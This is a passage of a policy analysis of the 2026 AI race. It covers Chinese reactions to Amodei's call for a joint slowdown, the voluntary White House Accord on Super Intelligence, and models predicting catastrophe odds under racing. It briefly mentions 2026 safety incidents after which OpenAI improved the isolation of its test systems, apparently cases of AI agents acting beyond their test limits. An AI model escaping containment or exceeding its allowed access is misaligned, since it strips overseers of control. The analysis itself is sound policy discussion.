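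Beijing didn't accept the proposal either. Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called for open and inclusive development of AI and warned that fear-mongering and confrontation would make AI harder to govern. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, quoted experts who saw the proposal as an attempt to preserve the American lead. One of them, the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua, said of the companies, "They all want others to slow down while they keep running."

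Amodei had also called for stricter controls on chip exports to China and for action against the copying of American models, which gave them some grounds for suspicion. To Beijing, a proposal to slow AI development while limiting China's chips could easily look like a plan to keep China in second place.

Trump and Xi were due to meet later that month. *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (Forlini, 2026) reported that experts expected no deal on slowing AI. The Korea Times suggested a more modest step: extending existing talks between the US Treasury and Chinese economic planners to cover loss of control, self-improving AI and crisis management. A line for reporting AI incidents could prevent one country from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it would not limit how fast either country developed AI and would do little to expose a hidden project.

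Leaders at the United Nations also called for restraint. In *Statement*, the Future of Life Institute's response on 24 September, Aguirre (2026) welcomed their calls for pacing and coordination but said the urgency of the situation required practical solutions.

On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Nvidia and Meta joined an agreement called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Gan describes it as a voluntary commitment to four layers of safety controls and audits, with no penalties and no limit on speed.

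Gan concludes that the accord would not slow the race, because each company would still gain as much as before by speeding up. Audits could reduce the danger somewhat if they led companies to do more safety work. In Gan's high-risk scenario, even if every company devoted a quarter of its computing power to safety, racing would carry a 54% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%. If the companies also followed a common rule on speed, the chance would be 4%.

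The accord's audits could still help make a speed limit possible. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, pacing depends on companies seeing each other's internal progress, which auditors could report. But the accord would need to cover that progress as well as safety controls, and American companies would learn nothing from it about Chinese ones.

### Whether the incidents changed behaviour

The year's safety incidents changed what company heads said. Amodei cited them as one of his two reasons for proposing a slower pace, and Altman described the July incident as the first that felt real in that way. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, Martin also attributes the alarm to the incidents and to researchers' warnings, but thinks a slowdown is unlikely because of the industry's competing incentives.

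The incidents also slowed one company, OpenAI, for a time. It paused its tests in July while it improved the isolation of its test systems. It later stopped training its most capable model for a little over two weeks, and in September its largest planned training run was reportedly still on hold.

But there is no sign that research slowed overall. OpenAI's researchers were using far more AI agents in October than in September, and METR's November estimate of the pace of progress was still well above the old trend. Two months is a short time to see a change, because the models companies released that autumn came from earlier research. A slowdown that began in September might not be visible until 2027.

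So far, this fits Tan's prediction that a limited disaster would not slow the race by itself, but the test is weak because the incidents hurt nobody and did little economic damage. Tan's argument also implies that people who trust their own company most have a reason to speed up when the danger seems greater, yet Amodei and Altman asked for a slower pace.

An incident's effect on the race may depend more on what people learn from it than on how alarming it is. In a variant of *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh assume that systems already in use stay dangerous after a company stops improving them. Companies then stop only if further progress would add enough to the danger. If an incident shows that AI is already more dangerous than people thought, but that the next model would be no worse, the companies race for longer because they have less left to lose. An incident slows them if it shows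 that the next model would be much more dangerous than the current one. Amodei made that kind of argument in his essay, warning that a similar but more capable group of agents could do catastrophic damage within a year.

### What each explanation predicted

The table sets what each explanation would lead one to expect from a call for a joint slowdown beside what happened in September 2026.

| Explanation | Prediction | What happened |
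|---|---|---|
| Delay is worth little | Developers see no use for extra time | Amodei said a year or two could greatly reduce the danger |
| Fear of a rival's first move | Nobody slows down without penalties or a share of the prize | The accord has neither, and sets no speed limit |
| Lack of trust | Rivals want restraint but insist on checks | Company heads backed joint pacing and outside evaluators |
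| Security rivalry | Each government sees restraint as helping the other | American officials cited China, and Chinese experts saw an American plan to stay ahead |
| Competition between companies | Companies accept a common rule but don't slow down alone | Company heads supported a common pace, but only OpenAI reported pauses of its own |
| Different beliefs about the danger | Those who are less worried oppose a slowdown | Trump and Sacks opposed it |

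Most of these predictions came true, but that gives little reason to prefer Tan's theory to other explanations. Rivalry between companies and lack of trust also imply that companies won't slow down much by themselves.

The explanation that delay is worth little does not fit Amodei's views in 2026, but it may fit earlier years. Amodei wrote that a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones, and compared it to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. If Amodei already thought so in 2023, the head of at least one leading company did not believe that delay was worth more than speed when research began to accelerate. But Amodei had kept building AI and had a reason to justify that afterwards, so the account may not reflect what Amodei thought at the time.

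Several of the largest companies asked the government for something close to a common rule on speed, and it declined. That refusal is harder to explain by competition between companies alone. The government could have acted, since earlier in 2026 it had cited national security to block Anthropic and OpenAI from releasing new models, and both companies complied until it reversed the orders.

Johnson and Bessent cited China to justify their positions, which fits the explanation that security rivalry drove the acceleration. Trump also seems to have thought he could control the danger without slowing down, which fits the explanation that beliefs about the danger differed. Neither reason shows what American officials would have wanted if China had agreed to slow down too. Johnson objected that a moratorium would give China an advantage, which might not be true of a pause that both countries could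 verify.

Lack of trust is the hardest of these explanations to test, because we would need to know how a government would act if it expected its rival to hold back. In their public replies to Amodei, neither government offered to hold back if the other did. The US government argued that China would not stop, and the experts in Global Times argued that American companies would not stop either.
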